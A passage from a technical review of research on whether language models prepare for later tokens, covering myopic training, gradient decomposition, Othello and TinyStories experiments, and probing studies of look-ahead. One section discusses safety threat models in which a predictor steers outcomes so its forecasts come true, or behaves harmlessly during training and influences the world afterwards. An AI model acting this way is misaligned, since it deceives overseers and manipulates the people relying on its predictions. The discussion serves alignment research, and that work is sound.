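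The training settings also changed with model size, although the two copies being compared always had the same settings. The 14- and 31-million-parameter models had a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and trained on 512 sequences per step. The largest had a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and trained on 64 per step, so it took about 156,000 steps, compared with about 20,000 for the smallest. At 70 million parameters, the size at which the gap began to grow, the learning rate dropped to less than a third of the smaller models' rate.

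The pseudonymous researcher janus (2023) describes similar results from earlier experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. Conjecture trained four normal and four myopic transformers with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the training settings separately for each architecture. The myopic models performed minimally worse at the smallest size, and the gap grew with model size. Janus gives no numbers, calls the experiments preliminary and warns readers not to treat them as strong evidence. Still, two groups with different set-ups found a growing gap, and it was also small for Wu and colleagues' GPT-2, which was about the size of Conjecture's smallest model.

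Preparation for later tokens could also plausibly grow with scale because a larger model can compute more at each position than an easy next token requires, and can make better use of what earlier positions prepared. But 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and with 64-token sequences no position could prepare for anything more than 63 tokens away. The experiments therefore can't detect longer-range preparation, such as analysing an early sentence in a long document because it might help with a question several pages later.

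### Preparing for later text and influencing it

Researchers in AI alignment were discussing whether language models are "myopic" before Wu and colleagues' experiments, but many of them worried instead that, if training rewards low loss over a whole text, a model might learn to write words that make the rest of the text easy to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which is about how to use very capable predictors safely, calls a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction it can, rather than choosing early outputs that make later predictions easier. A model can be myopic in this sense and still do a great deal of pre-caching.

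janus argues that ordinary training produces exactly this combination. Because gradients pass through attention, training rewards preparing information for later predictions. But under teacher forcing the later text is fixed, so there is no reward for choosing words that would make it more predictable.

In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrates the difference with a small model. It takes an input x and predicts z₁, then z₂. One part, f, turns x into an internal summary y. A second, g₁, predicts z₁ from y, and a third, g₂, predicts z₂ from y and the true z₁. Training adjusts f using both losses, so f may learn to put information into y that only g₂ can use. If f has limited capacity, this can make predictions of z₁ less accurate. In a transformer, f corresponds to the shared computation, and putting information into y for g₂ corresponds to pre-caching.

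Now suppose that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but hard to predict when z₁ is 1. Will g₁ learn to favour 0, to make the next prediction easier? We can put numbers on Oesterheld's example. Let z₁ be 0 in half of the training texts, and let z₂ take one of eight equally likely values whenever z₁ is 1. If the model gives z₁ = 0 a probability of q, its average loss, with perfect predictions of z₂, is

$$-\tfrac12\log q - \tfrac12\log(1-q) + \tfrac12\log 8.$$

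The last term is the loss on z₂, and q does not appear in it. The best choice is q = ½, the true frequency, with a total loss of 1.73. If we scored the model on text that it had written itself, it would write 0 with frequency q and the loss would be

$$-q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q) + (1-q)\log 8.$$

This is also 1.73 at q = ½, but it falls to zero at q = 1. The model would do best by always writing 0.

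The same difference appears in the gradient for texts of any length. If x is a text that the model samples from its own distribution p_θ, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\ell(x;\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\ell(x;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The last term makes texts with a high loss less likely, so it rewards the model for influencing what comes later. Under teacher forcing, x comes from a fixed set of documents, so this term does not exist. All the diagonal and off-diagonal terms in Wu and colleagues' table are part of the other term.

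Preparation must also stay inside the hidden states. In another of Oesterheld's examples, z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89. If g₂ is too weak to calculate 89 alone, g₁ could in principle help by outputting 55.0000000000034, because g₂ would then only need to add 34 to 55. But g₂ never receives the extra digits, because training gives it the true z₁. The digits also make the prediction of z₁ worse, so training would remove them if g₁ began to add them.

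One reader of janus's post questioned the claim that models will give up accuracy on the next token to predict later ones better, and asked whether a model with unlimited capacity would do this. Others replied that it would not, because the tradeoff arises only where two predictions compete for the same limited computation. This fits GPT-2's bonus of 0.02, and is another reason not to use the bonus to measure the amount of pre-caching.

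Thinking about later text can also improve the very next prediction. janus gives the example of chess, where a good player's next move is easier to predict after working out how the opponent might reply. The same reasoning applies to the rabbit couplet and to "an" before "accountant". Human poets often choose a rhyme and then write towards it, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict the words that lead there, and the diagonal terms reward this. The small gap that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2 is therefore not evidence against backward planning.

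### Can a predictor still learn to influence its text?

The argument from fixed text is correct about what training rewards, but a trained model also runs on text it writes itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that historical data contains no cases where the model's own prediction changed the outcome. Training on such data therefore gives the model no incentive either to account for these effects or to ignore them. How the model behaves once its outputs have consequences depends on how it generalises.

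Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts stock prices. It learns from old prices and news, and then investors begin to trade on its forecasts. If it forecasts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. A model that looked for forecasts likely to come true could pick this one because the forecast itself would cause the fall. They add that a more agent-like model might choose its early predictions to make later ones easier when a program feeds its output back in as input, as happens whenever a language model writes.

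The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* makes a stronger claim. It argues that training a very general predictor means optimising thousands of small internal decisions for accurate prediction, such as which inputs to examine and which calculations to run first. If the system later becomes able to affect what it predicts, the post argues, the natural generalisation is to use that ability to make its predictions more accurate. The post doesn't present this as certain.

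A commenter argued that gradient descent would weaken any part of the model that started making slightly worse predictions now to make later ones easier. This would raise the loss during training and bring no benefit, because the later text doesn't change. The author replied that a sufficiently capable system would behave like a harmless predictor throughout training and start influencing the world only afterwards, so it could not be distinguished from a harmless predictor during training.

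The commenter replied first that the same reasoning would support any odd behaviour outside training, including crashing or showing a picture of a paperclip, so it gives no particular reason to expect influence. The second reply was that gradient descent works by small improvements. A system that always detects whether it is in training would have to develop from one that sometimes gets this wrong, and each mistake would reduce its accuracy. The second argument seems the better one about how such a tendency could arise from next-token prediction alone. It is less reassuring if the tendency has some other source, or if it reduces accuracy so little that training hardly acts on it.

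One possible source is the text itself. Hubinger and colleagues call next-token training "a highly myopic objective", but they note that much of the text comes from people with long-term aims. To predict their writing well, a model needs some machinery for long-term planning, even if it uses that machinery only for prediction. Further training might then repurpose it, which they think is especially likely with reinforcement learning.

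The text may also depend on the model more loosely, because language models write more and more of it. janus thinks this partly breaks the assumption that training data is independent of the model's behaviour. One reader objected that the model being trained and the model that wrote the text are different systems, so there is no self-reference. Another suggested that the easiest way for a model to predict a copy of itself may be to use its own state. Both points seem right. Each document is fixed before a model trains on it, so the gradient still lacks the extra term. But a model that has learned to use its own tendencies as evidence about the text may behave differently when it writes the text itself.

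Reinforcement learning adds the missing term, because the model then trains on text it wrote. A later comment on janus's post makes this point about o1, an OpenAI model that learned by reinforcement to reason in writing before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, and training rewards tokens that lead to a good result. So if a model trained this way picks its words to suit a later one, it may not have learned this from next-token prediction.

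## Which part of the training signal creates a feature

Myopic training shows how much performance a model loses when it can't learn to prepare for later tokens, but not which features it would have prepared. Rofin and colleagues studied individual features. They call a feature useless for the next token if an optimal predictor of that token could do without it, and they asked which part of the gradient causes a model to compute such features.

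### Three routes to the same weights

The loss on the next token sends a gradient back through the hidden state h, at position i after layer k, to the weights that computed h. This is the direct part of the gradient. Losses on later tokens also send gradients back through h, by way of attention, and these make up the pre-cached part.

The rest of the gradient doesn't pass through h, but it still changes h because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a loss at position 12 trains the weights to compute something there, they will tend to compute it at position 5 too. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and they call the gradient that causes it the shared part.

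They separate the three parts with the stop-gradient operation from myopic training, applied this time to h alone. Write L_j for the loss on the prediction made at position j, and L_j^sg for the same loss with no gradient passing through h. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}\\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)\\
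\text{shared} &= \sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}
\end{aligned}$$

The stopped terms cancel when we add the three lines, which leaves the ordinary gradient of the total loss.

Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, a feature can arise through the shared route, in which weights trained at one position compute the feature at others. Suppose a feature helps predict the next token at position 12 and is useless everywhere else. The weights learn to compute it at position 12, and because every position shares those weights, they also compute it at position 5. The loss at position 12 therefore produced the feature at position 5, even though nothing uses it there. A computation counts as preparation only if it was learned because of later losses whose gradients reached it through the hidden state that holds it.

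This split also differs from the diagonal and off-diagonal terms that Wu and colleagues used, because it is relative to one hidden state. For example, a gradient that strengthens computation at position 6 because it helps at position 20 is pre-cached relative to position 6 but mostly shared relative to position 5. A small pre-cached part at one position therefore doesn't mean that preparation had little effect on the model as a whole.

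### Measuring the influence of each part

A feature here is a direction w in the hidden state, and its value is the inner product ⟨w, h⟩. Write θ* for the model's weights at the end of training. At any earlier point, with weights θ, the mismatch

$$R(\theta)=\tfrac12\big(\langle w,h_{\theta}\rangle-\langle w,h_{\theta^*}\rangle\big)^2$$

measures how far the feature still is from its final value on a given text. The influence of one part G of the gradient is

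$$I(G)=\langle\nabla_\theta R,\;G\rangle.$$

Gradient descent subtracts ηG from the weights, where η is the step size, and this lowers the mismatch by about η·I(G). If the influence I(G) is positive, this part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final value.

For example, suppose a feature has the value 0.4 and will end training at 1, so the mismatch is 0.18. If the direct part of the next step raises the value by 0.01, it reduces the mismatch by about 0.006, and if the shared part lowers the value by 0.002, it increases the mismatch by about 0.0012. Rofin and colleagues add up these contributions over all of training. The mismatch ends at zero, so the three totals together roughly account for the mismatch at the start.

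The calculation requires the final weights and the direction w, which exist only after training, so Rofin and colleagues train each model twice. After the first run, they fit linear probes, each of which gives a direction. They then repeat the run with the same random seed and data order, and calculate the influences at every step. Their optimiser, Adam, uses running averages of the gradient, so they keep a separate average for each of the three parts and rescale them all in the same way.

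The method explains how a direction came to hold the information it has at the end of training, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that direction.

### Two tasks with three symbols

Rofin and colleagues first tested their ideas on two artificial tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, the first ten tokens are random, and the next ten come from whichever token was most frequent among the first ten. The feature of interest is "the most frequent token so far". It doesn't help predict the next token until the tenth position, because all the tokens up to then are random.

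In Conditioned Majority, the second half comes from whichever token most often followed the token A in the first half. A natural solution uses two layers of attention. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous position and records whether its token was A. In the second, a later position counts the tokens marked as following A. The feature of interest, "the preceding token is A", is equally useless while the model is reading random tokens.

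The researchers trained two-layer transformers on both tasks, with and without myopic training. To remove circuit sharing, they also trained versions with one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. The second set could still use the hidden states from the first. When a model has both myopic training and separate weights, the weights for the first half get no training signal from the second half. The table gives the accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten runs.

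| Task | Normal, same weights | Normal, separate weights | Myopic, same weights | Myopic, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Majority doesn't require preparation, because every hidden state already contains its own token and one attention head can count them. Probes still found "the most frequent token so far" during the random half. The shared part of the training signal influenced this feature most before the tenth position, and the direct part influenced it most at the tenth, where the model first needs it. The weights had learned to count for one position and also counted at the others. Probes recovered the feature least reliably from models with both changes.

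No myopic model solved Conditioned Majority, because the task's first step helps only later positions and nothing rewards it without the pre-cached part of the training signal. In normal models with separate weights, influence measurements showed that the pre-cached part produced the feature, as expected. They showed no clear pattern in normal models that used the same weights throughout, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that those models had found a shortcut.

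### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour. Transformers trained only on lists of moves, usually called OthelloGPT, represent the colours of the pieces on the board.

Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version on about five million games of random legal moves. In random games the best possible prediction depends only on which moves are legal, so the researchers could test every occupied square by changing the colour of its piece. They counted a square as useful for predicting the next token if this changed the set of legal moves, and as useless otherwise. In every layer, probes recovered the useful squares better than the useless ones, and the difference grew with depth.

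The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part, based on the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

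For the useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The other two parts are positive, which explains why the model represents these squares at all, and the missing direct part explains why it represents them less well. Rofin and colleagues emphasise that both remaining parts contribute, but the shared part is much larger. At the midpoints of the intervals, the shared part is about 6.4, the pre-cached part 1.8 and the total 7.2. The model seems to represent these squares mostly because the same weights track the board at positions where the squares do matter.

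Pre-caching still matters in Othello. When Rofin and colleagues trained a myopic version, training was less stable, the model predicted moves less well, and probes recovered much less of the board. This is compatible with the table because myopic training removes the reward for preparation at every position, while the table counts as pre-cached only what passed through one hidden state at a time and puts rewards for preparation elsewhere in the shared row. All the figures in the table come from a single training run, so the intervals don't cover differences between runs. The researchers describe the results for individual squares as noisy. The direct part seemed to matter less relative to the pre-cached part later in the game, but they want more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

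### Why the board model looks fragile

Researchers disagree about how well OthelloGPT represents the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes a test that gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tuned an Othello transformer on 100 labelled examples, looked at how it labelled other game openings, and repeated this with new labels. A score of 1 means the model labels two different boards independently, as it should if it relies on the board, and a score of 0 means it always labels them alike. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves, so it treated boards as more similar when they allowed the same next moves.

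The influence figures fit this well. If two boards have the same legal moves, the differences between them have no effect on the next token, and OthelloGPT learns such differences without the direct part of the gradient. The figures also fit a result from the same study that sounds more favourable. The researchers fine-tuned models to report which colour had more pieces on the board, which depends on every piece, including those with no effect on the next move. The transformer first trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. So the model has information about squares that don't affect the next move, and can learn to use it given enough examples.

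Rofin and colleagues also cite an earlier study as evidence of fragility, but their explanation fits it less well. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two Othello transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. They checked whether each model allowed the same continuations after different move sequences that led to the same board. The championship model scored 0.00 and the synthetic model 0.98. When they replaced 10% of a model's moves with other legal moves chosen at random, the championship model completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, and the synthetic model 97%.

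The model that failed was trained on championship games, while Rofin and colleagues trained theirs on random ones. A weak direct signal for some squares can't fully explain the failure, because the model trained on synthetic games would have had the same weak signal, and it passed. The range of the data seems a better explanation. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, where a model trained on random walks learned more about the street map than one trained on shortest paths.

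The synthetic model's success doesn't show that each of its hidden states contains an accurate board either. The test compares long continuations, and the model can use all the earlier moves again at every later position. It may represent a square poorly at one position but accurately by the time that square affects whether a move is legal.

Vafa and colleagues also give an extreme example of how little a model needs to know about a game to predict a legal next move. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A model that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The number of disks in a column affects which moves are legal only once the column is full, so for most of the game the direct part of the gradient would do little to train a model to count them.

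### Children's stories

Rofin and colleagues then trained tiny language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Myopic training raised these models' average loss over ten runs from 2.53 to 3.29.

To find out what the myopic models lacked, the researchers labelled each token with its part of speech and its grammatical role in the sentence, using the ten most common labels of each kind. They also recorded how far through the original story each token came. The models saw only 64 tokens starting from a random point, so they had to infer how far through the story they were from the content.

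Probes recovered the grammatical features about as well from myopic models as from normal ones. In the normal models, the direct part influenced these features significantly more than the pre-cached part did in all four layers. A model can therefore learn simple syntax without preparing for later tokens, which makes sense because the current word's part of speech helps predict the next word.

For the position in the story, however, the pre-cached part had significantly more influence than the direct part in the second and third layers, and this influence appeared only after some training. Rofin and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-caching serves more complex properties of a text. One feature is limited evidence for such a general claim, and the direct part was still larger in the first layer.

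None of these 21 features accounts for the difference in loss. A myopic model with the same grammatical information as a normal one still assigned the correct token roughly half as much probability, and we don't know what it was missing. It may have lacked induction heads, two-layer circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed. These circuits need each position to record the preceding token, as in Conditioned Majority. But in ordinary text, unlike in random tokens, the preceding token helps predict the next one, so even myopic training rewards recording it.

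### Two very different gaps

The difference of 0.76 is more than six times the 0.12 gap that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. Rofin and colleagues conclude that generating coherent text requires pre-caching, although they measured only the loss, not the quality of generated stories. Wu and colleagues had favoured the breadcrumbs hypothesis for small models, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

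| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Passages for reading comprehension | Children's stories |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers in a hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Different 64-token sequences | 4.6 million | 256,000 |
| Training steps | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences per step | 512 | 1,024 |
| Where myopic training blocks the gradient | Before the key and value weights | After the key and value weights |
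| Loss, normal and myopic | 3.28 and 3.40 | 2.53 and 3.29 |

Model size doesn't obviously explain the difference. Excluding token embeddings, the TinyStories model has about 0.8 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2. The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which would suggest a smaller gap here. But the smallest Pythia model had 14 million parameters, and the trend may not continue below that. A very small model can do so little computation at each position that it may depend more on computation done at earlier ones.

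The stories may also contribute to the large gap. Characters and objects recur in them, so a model might gain more from organising what it has read. But this is speculation, and it is equally plausible that simple stories call for less preparation than web passages. The short training more easily explains a large gap. The TinyStories models saw about a million sequences, counting repeats, and if myopic models merely learn more slowly, further training would close some of the gap.

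The point at which each study blocks the gradient deserves the most suspicion. Wu and colleagues block it before the weights W_V turn an earlier hidden state h_j into its value, the vector that a later position takes from it. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it afterwards:

$$v_j = W_V\,\mathrm{sg}(h_j)\quad\text{(Wu)}\qquad\qquad v_j=\mathrm{sg}(W_V h_j)\quad\text{(Rofin)}$$

The same difference applies to the keys, the vectors that determine how well two positions match, and to the weights W_K that compute them. In Wu and colleagues' version, the loss at a later position can still adjust both sets of weights. In the version that Rofin and colleagues describe, it can't adjust how those weights process earlier positions. The weights learn only from cases in which a position attends to itself, but the model also has to use them to read earlier positions.

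Rofin and colleagues' myopic models therefore lose both the reward for preparation and part of the training for reading earlier states, prepared or not. They can still learn to read somewhat, because the loss continues to train the queries, which help determine which earlier positions each position attends to, and the weights that process the result. The myopic model with a single set of weights perfectly solved Majority, a task that requires reading earlier tokens. But counting three symbols is much easier than using earlier text to predict a story.

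No one has run both versions on the same model and data, so we can't separate the contributions to the 0.76. Until someone does, the figure is weak evidence that pre-caching matters more in language than Wu and colleagues found. The comparison of features is safer, because it shows that grammatical features remain even under the harsher restriction.

### Features in Gemma 2

Training a large language model twice to measure influences would be extremely expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used a substitute that needs only the finished model. A sparse autoencoder, one of the sparse-feature methods, had already divided the hidden states after layer 15 into 16,384 features. The researchers found texts in which a feature was especially active, set it to zero at its most active token, and compared the model's predictions for the next ten tokens with and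 without the feature. They kept the text fixed, so any effect on later predictions must have travelled through attention.

Write D_j for the change in the prediction of token j, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For a feature removed at position i,

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}D_j}{D_{i+1}}.$$

A feature with Q = 3 has three times as much effect on the later tokens together as on the next one. Rofin and colleagues show that Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, provided that the model fits its data perfectly and the change is small. The approximation holds only near the finished model, so Q estimates which losses would restore the feature if something disturbed it. These may not be the losses that first created it. Q also leaves out the shared part, which was the largest part for the useless squares in Othello.

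The researchers discarded features with little effect on any token, which left 14,565. They noticed that features with very high or very low Q often had to do with programming or text structure. The highest value was about 13,700, for a feature that responds to class and method definitions. The lowest was 0.002, for a feature that responds to references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages. The ten lowest also included features for the article "An" and for articles before nouns.

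To test this impression, the researchers had one language model classify the features using descriptions written by another. On a logarithmic scale, Q had a standard deviation of 1.63 for features related to code, mathematics or text structure, and 1.23 for the others. One standard deviation multiplies or divides Q by about 5.1 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. Steering gave some further support. When the researchers strengthened features with high Q while Gemma wrote freely, it produced more code and punctuation than average. Strengthening features with low Q had no such effect.

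Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text requires more preparation, because reading a program means keeping track of its structure. That is a plausible explanation for the high values, but Q is a ratio, so it can also be large because its denominator is small. In code, the next token is often nearly certain, such as a bracket after the name of a function. Removing a feature hardly changes such a prediction, so Q becomes very large even if the effect on later tokens is modest. When the later tokens are the predictable ones, Q becomes very small. Code mixes predictable and unpredictable tokens, so it could produce extreme values in both directions without any extra preparation. The researchers also average Q over several texts, and a single text with a tiny denominator can dominate the average. The steering results confirm the connection with code but don't distinguish between these explanations.

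### Does look-ahead come from breadcrumbs?

Rofin and colleagues used Q to test whether pre-cached features are the ones that make later tokens readable from a hidden state. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma's hidden state, a method similar to the earlier Future Lens. For each feature, they measured how close its direction was to the directions that a map relied on most. If pre-caching were responsible for look-ahead, features with high Q should have been the closest.

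The correlation was negative for every map. The directions that predicted later tokens tended to belong to features with low Q, which mainly affect the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that look-ahead in language models comes from similarities between the features needed at different positions rather than from "implicit planning".

The experiment is evidence against the idea that features with mostly delayed effects are the main source of the information a simple linear predictor uses to predict the next few tokens. It is much weaker evidence about how much pre-caching takes place. In the exclusive-or process, for example, a network could store the first bit purely for later use, but a linear map predicting the third bit from it would give it no weight, because the second bit is missing. The same is true of the sines that Wu and colleagues'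 network stored for a later sum. Much useful preparation probably has this form, because the model has to combine it with later words.

Each map also has to work for all kinds of text. Most of its success will come from common words and set phrases, and a feature that is active in one text out of ten thousand can add very little to that success, however much it matters in that text. A representation of a rhyme word would be such a rare feature. Five tokens may also be too few to reach the end of a line of verse.

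Inferring from breadcrumbs that a model does not plan has a deeper problem, because backward planning can itself count as a breadcrumb, since the next-token loss can reward it. Suppose a model writing the carrot couplet represents "rabbit" early and uses that representation to choose the words that lead to the rhyme. Removing the representation would change the next word, so the denominator of Q would be large and Q might well be low. The representation would also help a linear map predict "rabbit" when the word is only a few tokens away. Backward planning would then contribute to the negative correlation that Rofin and colleagues observed.

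## Reading later text from hidden states

Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps on Gemma 2 and found that the most useful directions mainly helped predict the next token. Their maps follow the design of an older experiment. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the text beyond the next token can be read from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York". The hidden state at "in", where the model is about to predict "New", may already contain "York".

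Pal and colleagues tried two kinds of decoder. The first was a linear map from the hidden state to the model's later prediction, fitted on 100,000 tokens from the Pile. For the second, they copied the hidden state into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and looked at what the model predicted there. The most successful version replaced the unrelated words with ten vectors trained to make GPT-J predict the later tokens.

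For the token after the next one, this trained prompt matched GPT-J's later prediction in just over 48% of cases. The linear maps matched it in about a quarter of cases, and a baseline built from counts of token pairs matched it in 20%. Two tokens further on, the trained prompt still matched in 47% of cases, while the linear maps had dropped to about 15%.

The trained prompt held up so well on the fourth token ahead because the researchers gave it the three tokens in between as well as the hidden state. The linear maps received only the hidden state, so their lower figures are the better measure of look-ahead. Measuring how much the hidden state contributed to the 47% would require running the same prompt on the same intervening tokens without the hidden state.

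The test text was also easier than average, because Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. When GPT-J was more than 90% confident of its next token, the trained prompt got the one after it right 95% of the time, compared with 26% when GPT-J's confidence was below 30%. This suggests that set phrases contributed a lot, although names made up of several tokens were no easier to predict than other text.

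Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured how quickly this kind of look-ahead fades in newer and larger models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They let each model continue passages from the Pile, trained linear probes on 1,000 of the continuations and tested them on another 200. They counted a probe as correct if the right token was among its top five predictions. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no better at any layer than always predicting the most frequent tokens. The experiment was a control for a study of rhyme, in which similar probes did much better at about the same distance.

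This rules out the idea that models routinely store the exact words of the next line or two in a form that a linear probe can easily find. But a hidden state may well encode vaguer information, such as that the coming sentence is about tax, which would hardly help a probe guess whether the eighth word is "the". The probes also had little chance to learn what a hidden state looks like eight tokens before a particular rare word, because a thousand passages contain few examples of any such word.

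### Properties of a whole answer

Some probes target general properties of later text rather than specific words. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict six properties of an answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

| Property | What the prompts contained |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | General questions and instructions |
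| Number of reasoning steps | Mathematics problems |
| Which animal appears | The opening of a story, with a request to introduce a new animal |
| Which option the model picks after explaining its reasons | Common-sense questions |
| Whether the option it picks is correct | Medical and science questions |
| Whether it takes the right side on a claim | True and false statements |

They tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, along with the base versions, which had no instruction tuning. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. In the chat models, the predicted lengths and step counts were close to the true ones, while the correlations were weaker in the base models. For the other four properties, probes beat chance on both kinds of model, even when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Within each family of chat models, predictions of length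 and of the animal were better for the larger models. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment as part of a critique. With four possible animals, probes on Llama-3 8B reached an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. The same method scored below 0.5 on several Qwen-3 models.

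Dong and colleagues used hidden states from before the first word of an answer, but they enlarged their datasets by also cutting answers off several tokens before the revealing word and adding the hidden states from those points. Their scores may therefore include some easier predictions from partway through an answer. They also found that predictions were good at the start of an answer, worse in the middle and good again near the end. They suggest that the model plans the whole answer, then concentrates on local wording, then returns to the plan. But if most of the training examples came from the start and from just before the revealing word, the probes would do best at those two places whether or not the model works this way.

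The difference between chat and base models might mean that instruction tuning teaches a model to prepare for the length of its answer. But tuning also makes answers more regular, so that a factual question, for example, reliably gets three paragraphs. This regularity alone would make length easier to predict from the prompt.

Linear probes can also predict whether a model's answer will be correct, which depends on the world as well as on the text. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the hidden states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, taken after the model had read a trivia question but before it answered. The direction learned from trivia questions also worked on other datasets of factual questions. The probes predicted correctness better than the models' own statements of confidence and better than predictors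 with no access to hidden states. They usually gave low scores to questions that the model went on to answer with "I don't know".

Whether a model will answer correctly is harder to predict from its hidden states when it reasons at length first. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measures this with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. The paper suggests that reasoning turns the signal into a nonlinear form, but the probe reads the hidden state before the model has written any reasoning. It seems at least as likely that long reasoning changes which questions the model gets right, so that success depends on the question in a more complex way.

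### The topic of the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for information about a whole paragraph in the hidden states at the line break before it. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to a million texts and used two decoders. The first copies the hidden states at the line break into an otherwise empty context and lets the model continue from there. The second is a linear map from the hidden states to a list of 1,024 numbers, which a separate program turns into a paragraph of text. Another language model then compared each decoded paragraph with the one Llama had written.

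| What the decoder had to work with | Same or related subject area | Shares details and supporting facts |
|---|---|---|
| An empty context | 4% | – |
| The first 5 tokens of the real paragraph | – | 17% |
| The first 10 tokens of the real paragraph | 51% | – |
| Hidden states, copied into an empty context | 43% | 15% |
| Hidden states, through the linear map | 76% | 3% |
| The whole preceding text | 99% | 79% |

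The hidden states were about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph, by a general measure of similarity. The linear map recovered the subject more often but almost none of the detail. The same approach worked less well when decoding an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt. Only 24% of the decoded outlines shared even minimal detail with the real one.

Pochinkov and colleagues tested when information about a later paragraph appears in the hidden states. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to write two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They then copied hidden states from successive positions into an empty context and measured how similar the resulting text was to the second paragraph. The similarity averaged 0.12 before the line break, 0.48 at the line break and 0.65 after it. So the hidden states apparently carried little information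 about the second topic until the model was about to write about it, even though the topic was in the prompt. At the line break, the topic already helps predict the next word, so the loss on that word alone could explain why the information is there.

### Predictability that grows as a model writes

Later text can also become easier to read from a model's hidden states as an answer goes on (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*). The researchers asked two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults, one after another. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses, and each sequence started from a different height. The researchers used linear regression to predict later guesses from earlier hidden states.

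As in *Future Lens*, predictions got much worse with distance. But when Yan and colleagues kept the distance fixed at eight tokens, from a comma to the third number after it, predictions improved as the sequence went on. R², the share of variance explained, rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1.0 for Qwen.

They explain this with a Bayesian argument. A prompt written by a person differs slightly from text the model would write, so the model is at first uncertain what kind of continuation the prompt calls for and relies on general patterns. As the numbers it generates fill the context, this uncertainty shrinks and the model settles on one way of continuing. On this account, early hidden states predict later numbers badly because the plan changes, which is the "false first step" of the title.

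A simpler explanation for the rise in R² is that the sequences may have become repetitive. The models always wrote the most probable next token, which easily leads to repeating text. If a sequence of heights starts to repeat, the third number ahead is as easy to predict as 12 or 14 in "0, 2, 4, 6", and R² rises without any change in planning. The regressions also had only 69 sequences to fit hidden states of about 4,000 numbers, and R² measured how well they fitted those same sequences. That could inflate all the values, but it is less likely to explain the rise, because every position had the same number of sequences.

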